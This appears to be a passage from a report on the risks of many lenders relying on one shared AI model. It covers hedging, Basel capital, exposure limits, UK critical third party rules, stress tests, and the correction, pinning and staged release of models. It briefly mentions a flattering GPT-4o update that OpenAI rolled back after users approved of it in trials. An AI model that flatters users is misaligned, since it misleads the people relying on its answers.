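A hedge is an asset that gains value when the shared factor causes losses. A bank that fears a recession can buy credit default swaps, or sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The share of the variance that a hedge removes is at most the square of its correlation with the losses, so a hedge with a correlation of 0.9 removes at most 81%, and one with a correlation of 0.3 at most 9%.

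A lender that worries about its payslip model could bet against the shares of the model's developer, if they trade publicly, but the share price would probably correlate only weakly with the model's errors. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the American midterm elections that November, as investors reconsidered the scale, pace and cost of investment in AI. A lender with this hedge would have made money even though its model had not got worse. If the model had slowly deteriorated instead, the shares might not have moved.

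Some errors do create winners. If a popular model overvalues used cars, dealers gain by selling at the inflated prices, while lenders end up with too little collateral. A dealer and a lender could agree that one will pay the other based on the gap between the model's valuations and later auction prices. But once they could see a steady gap, correcting the valuations would be simpler, so the contract would be useful only for errors nobody had noticed yet.

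Wrongful rejections are harder to hedge. When one lender turns away a good applicant, a rival usually gains a customer, so an investor with shares in both loses little. This hedge fails when lenders' errors are correlated, because no rival gains if every lender rejects the same person. A second model that erred in the opposite direction from the first would also be a hedge, but studies of language models have mostly found positive correlations between their errors.

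### Capital

The Basel Committee's capital rule shows how much depends on an assumed correlation. Before an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital a bank needs, as a fraction of the loan, is

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ·Φ⁻¹(0.999))/√(1−ρ)) − PD]

PD is the probability of default, LGD is the fraction of the loan that the bank loses in a default, and Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier. The first term in the square brackets is the share of loans that default in a one-in-a-thousand year. The formula subtracts PD because the bank should already have allowed for the defaults it expects.

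If a loan has a 2% chance of default and the bank would recover nothing after a default, the bank needs capital equal to 5.1% of the loan at the Committee's 4% correlation for revolving consumer credit. At the 15% correlation for mortgages, it needs 15.6%. The threefold difference comes entirely from the correlation, which nobody can observe directly and which regulators had to choose.

A lender could hold a similar reserve against errors by its payslip model. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, and each error costs $1,000. It expects to lose $300,000 a year but could lose $500,000, so it needs a $200,000 reserve to cover the difference. If it never checks the model, it needs the same reserve again the next year. But if it checks the first 1,000 decisions, finds that the rate is 5% and replaces the model immediately, the extra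 loss is only about $20,000. The right reserve depends heavily on how quickly the lender would notice a problem, a factor the Basel formula doesn't include.

A developer that promised to compensate its customers for such errors would need enough in reserve to pay them all at once. If 1,000 such lenders never checked their decisions, the extra $200,000 each would add up to $200 million. Similarly, under the Basel rule, the capital needed per loan doesn't fall as a bank makes more loans. But a developer needs capital only for losses it has to pay, and most of the losses from a wrong answer now fall on users or the people they serve. Lawmakers would have to decide who is liable before anyone could calculate the reserve. The Bank of England similarly judged that questions of liability and redress for AI agents that act for consumers needed rapid answers.

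The basic capital rule assumes that a bank lends in many places, so British supervisors require extra capital from banks whose lending is concentrated in one region. According to the Bank of England, this extra requirement averages about 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A regulator could similarly require extra capital from a bank that bases all its credit decisions on one model.

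Setting the charge would be difficult, though. In the 2025 stress test, banks that concentrated on Britain lost less capital on average than those active in many countries, and supervisors now plan to reduce the geographic charge for concentrated banks. The supervisors had decades of loan losses to work with, while a charge for relying on one AI model would be based on much less evidence.

### Limits on exposure

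Capital absorbs a bank's losses on many loans, but a default on one huge loan could use it all up. The Basel Committee's large-exposures standard, in force since 2019, therefore limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The limit is 15% for exposures between the largest global banks. Two companies count as one borrower if one controls the other or if the failure of one would probably bring down the other.

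The nearest precedent in computing is the proposal by Geer and colleagues that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry. The formula for a market with several models gives a rough estimate of what similar limits could achieve for AI. The table uses Chen's correlations, 0.80 between copies and 0.42 between different models, and assumes that every deployment answers the same questions and that each model has exactly the largest share allowed.

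| Largest share for any model | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80σ² |
| 50% | 0.61σ² |
| 25% | 0.52σ² |
| 10% | 0.46σ² |

No limit could bring the variance below 0.42σ², so the 50% limit achieves half the possible reduction. The limit could also increase errors. If the best model errs 5% of the time and the next best 8%, moving half the users to the weaker model raises the average error rate to 6.5%.

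The rule about connected borrowers would be essential, because without it a regulator would count every product that other companies built on a popular model as a separate model. A regulator would also need to know which companies use which models. From March 18, 2027, British financial firms will have to report the outside suppliers they depend on most, and the Bank of England expects this to help reveal concentrations. However, a list of suppliers may still omit the model inside each supplier's product.

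Britain has so far chosen to supervise important suppliers instead of limiting their market share. The finance ministry can designate a company as a critical third party, which lets regulators gather information from it, assess its resilience and enforce rules on the services it provides to the financial system. The ministry designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. It added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

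None of the nine designated providers is mainly a developer of AI models, although some sell access to them. Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate specific AI firms later, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The regime is meant to manage the risk that a supplier's service will fail or be disrupted, so it suits outages better than wrong answers. The Bank of England expects the regime to only partly address some of the risks from the most advanced AI.

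### Stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator invents a disaster, such as a deep recession, and banks calculate whether they would survive it. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee called for tests of AI-driven shocks, as reported by Gerace (2026) in *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*. The Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and markets, adding AI to its tests of cyber attacks and operational failures, and working with other authorities to simulate trading agents that might all behave alike.

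BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, became public in June. It will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It will also examine which conditions make the models' decisions more or less correlated. This resembles the experiment by Ross and colleagues, except that central banks will choose the conditions.

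The Bank of England may run a full AI stress test later. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cited one unnamed source who said AI was an option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise and another who said the Bank had decided nothing. The current exercise, which focuses on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

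These plans cover several different dangers. A fall in AI shares could hurt banks even if every model worked perfectly, and an attacker who uses AI can do damage even if no bank's model makes a mistake. *Project Logos* comes closest to testing correlated decisions, but it concerns investment portfolios. None of the plans describes a test in which lenders share a model that misjudges borrowers for a year before anyone notices.

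Regulators could run part of such a test on real systems. They could send the same 1,000 invented payslips to all ten lenders and count how many all ten misread. A bank can only estimate how its borrowers would behave in a recession, but this test would record how the lenders' systems actually respond. Regulators could also ask each lender how long it would take to notice the errors and whether it had another system ready. They would still need a simulation to predict what would happen if all ten discovered the flaw at the same time and stopped lending.

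### Correcting every copy at once

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer. OpenAI, for example, rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. A developer can also test the shared model before anyone depends on it. The Bank of England considers such testing important for safe use, including testing by specialists such as the UK government's AI Security Institute.

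Correcting a model changes only its future answers. If the payslip model has wrongly rejected people for a year, the ten lenders need records of which version made each decision to identify the applicants affected. They can then run the stored payslips through the corrected model and contact the people it would have approved. This will be too late for some, who will have borrowed elsewhere or lost the house they wanted to buy, but a bank has no comparable way to reverse its losses after a recession.

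A correction that helps most users can also cause errors for those who had already adjusted for the problem themselves. Suppose one lender noticed its car valuations were 0.2% too high and started lowering them by that amount. If the developer later removes the bias without telling its customers, this lender's valuations will be 0.2% too low.

Withdrawing a model is more drastic. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Regulators face the same difficulty with trading. In June 2026, Breeden said officials were considering "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Stock exchanges already pause trading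 when prices fall by a set amount. These pauses work because everyone can see the price, so they would not help with a payslip model that was slightly biased for years. A lender that stops using such a model also needs a substitute it has already tested, or it will have to stop lending.

### Faulty updates and missed corrections

The update system that lets a developer fix every copy can also send a mistake to all of them. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

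Users can protect themselves by pinning a version, which means choosing a dated release of a model and staying on it. Developers often offer this option to business customers. Chen recorded the exact dated version of each model in the main experiments, and a lender has a similar reason to do so, since its tests apply only to the version it tested. But if the developer finds that the pinned version misreads the payslips of people with two jobs and fixes the problem in the next version, the lender keeps making the mistake until it switches. Developers also eventually retire old versions, so customers who put off switching may all have to do it on the same day.

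Pinning may also protect less than users expect. Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but that setting did not apply to the type of file that caused the crash. Similarly, an AI developer might leave a model's weights alone but change the filters around them.

When users download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Users can also undo some corrections; the Bank of England notes that safeguards on such models are easier to disable or remove. But a faulty update can't reach these users unless they install it, and they can keep working if the developer's service goes down.

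### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small share of users first and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. How much this helps depends on how quickly people find out whether an answer was right.

Suppose that 1,000 lenders each make 10,000 decisions a year with the same model, and an update raises its error rate from 5% to 6%. As calculated earlier, an 80% chance of detecting this change takes about 8,150 decisions with each version. If all the lenders get the update at once, they make that many decisions in about seven hours. But if checking each answer takes two weeks, they will have made about 3,900 extra errors by the time those 8,150 decisions have been checked.

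If only ten lenders get the update, they need about 30 days to make 8,150 decisions and then two weeks to finish checking them. In those six weeks they make about 120 extra errors. If the checks were instant, both methods would lead to about 80 extra errors, because each needs the same number of decisions. A staged release has the advantage because few lenders use the update while the checks are under way.

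Giving the update to ten lenders first also provides a comparison group. The 990 lenders still on the old version are handling the same month's applications, so a new payslip layout should affect both groups. If the error rate rises only among the ten, the update is probably the cause, provided the ten are typical of the rest.

Large failures show up much sooner. If the update raised the error rate to 50%, it would take about 20 decisions to reveal the problem, and the ten lenders would make that many in less than two hours. But a trial can miss a flaw that affects only a rare kind of payslip, because the ten lenders may not receive any of that kind. It can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update did when users approved of the flattery.

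Delaying an update does harm when the update is a repair. If the repair would lower the error rate from 6% to 5%, the 990 lenders that wait six weeks for it make about 11,900 avoidable errors. Developers have good reason to release repairs faster than new features. But repairs can be faulty too. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to help its software detect new attacks, and the company said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages.
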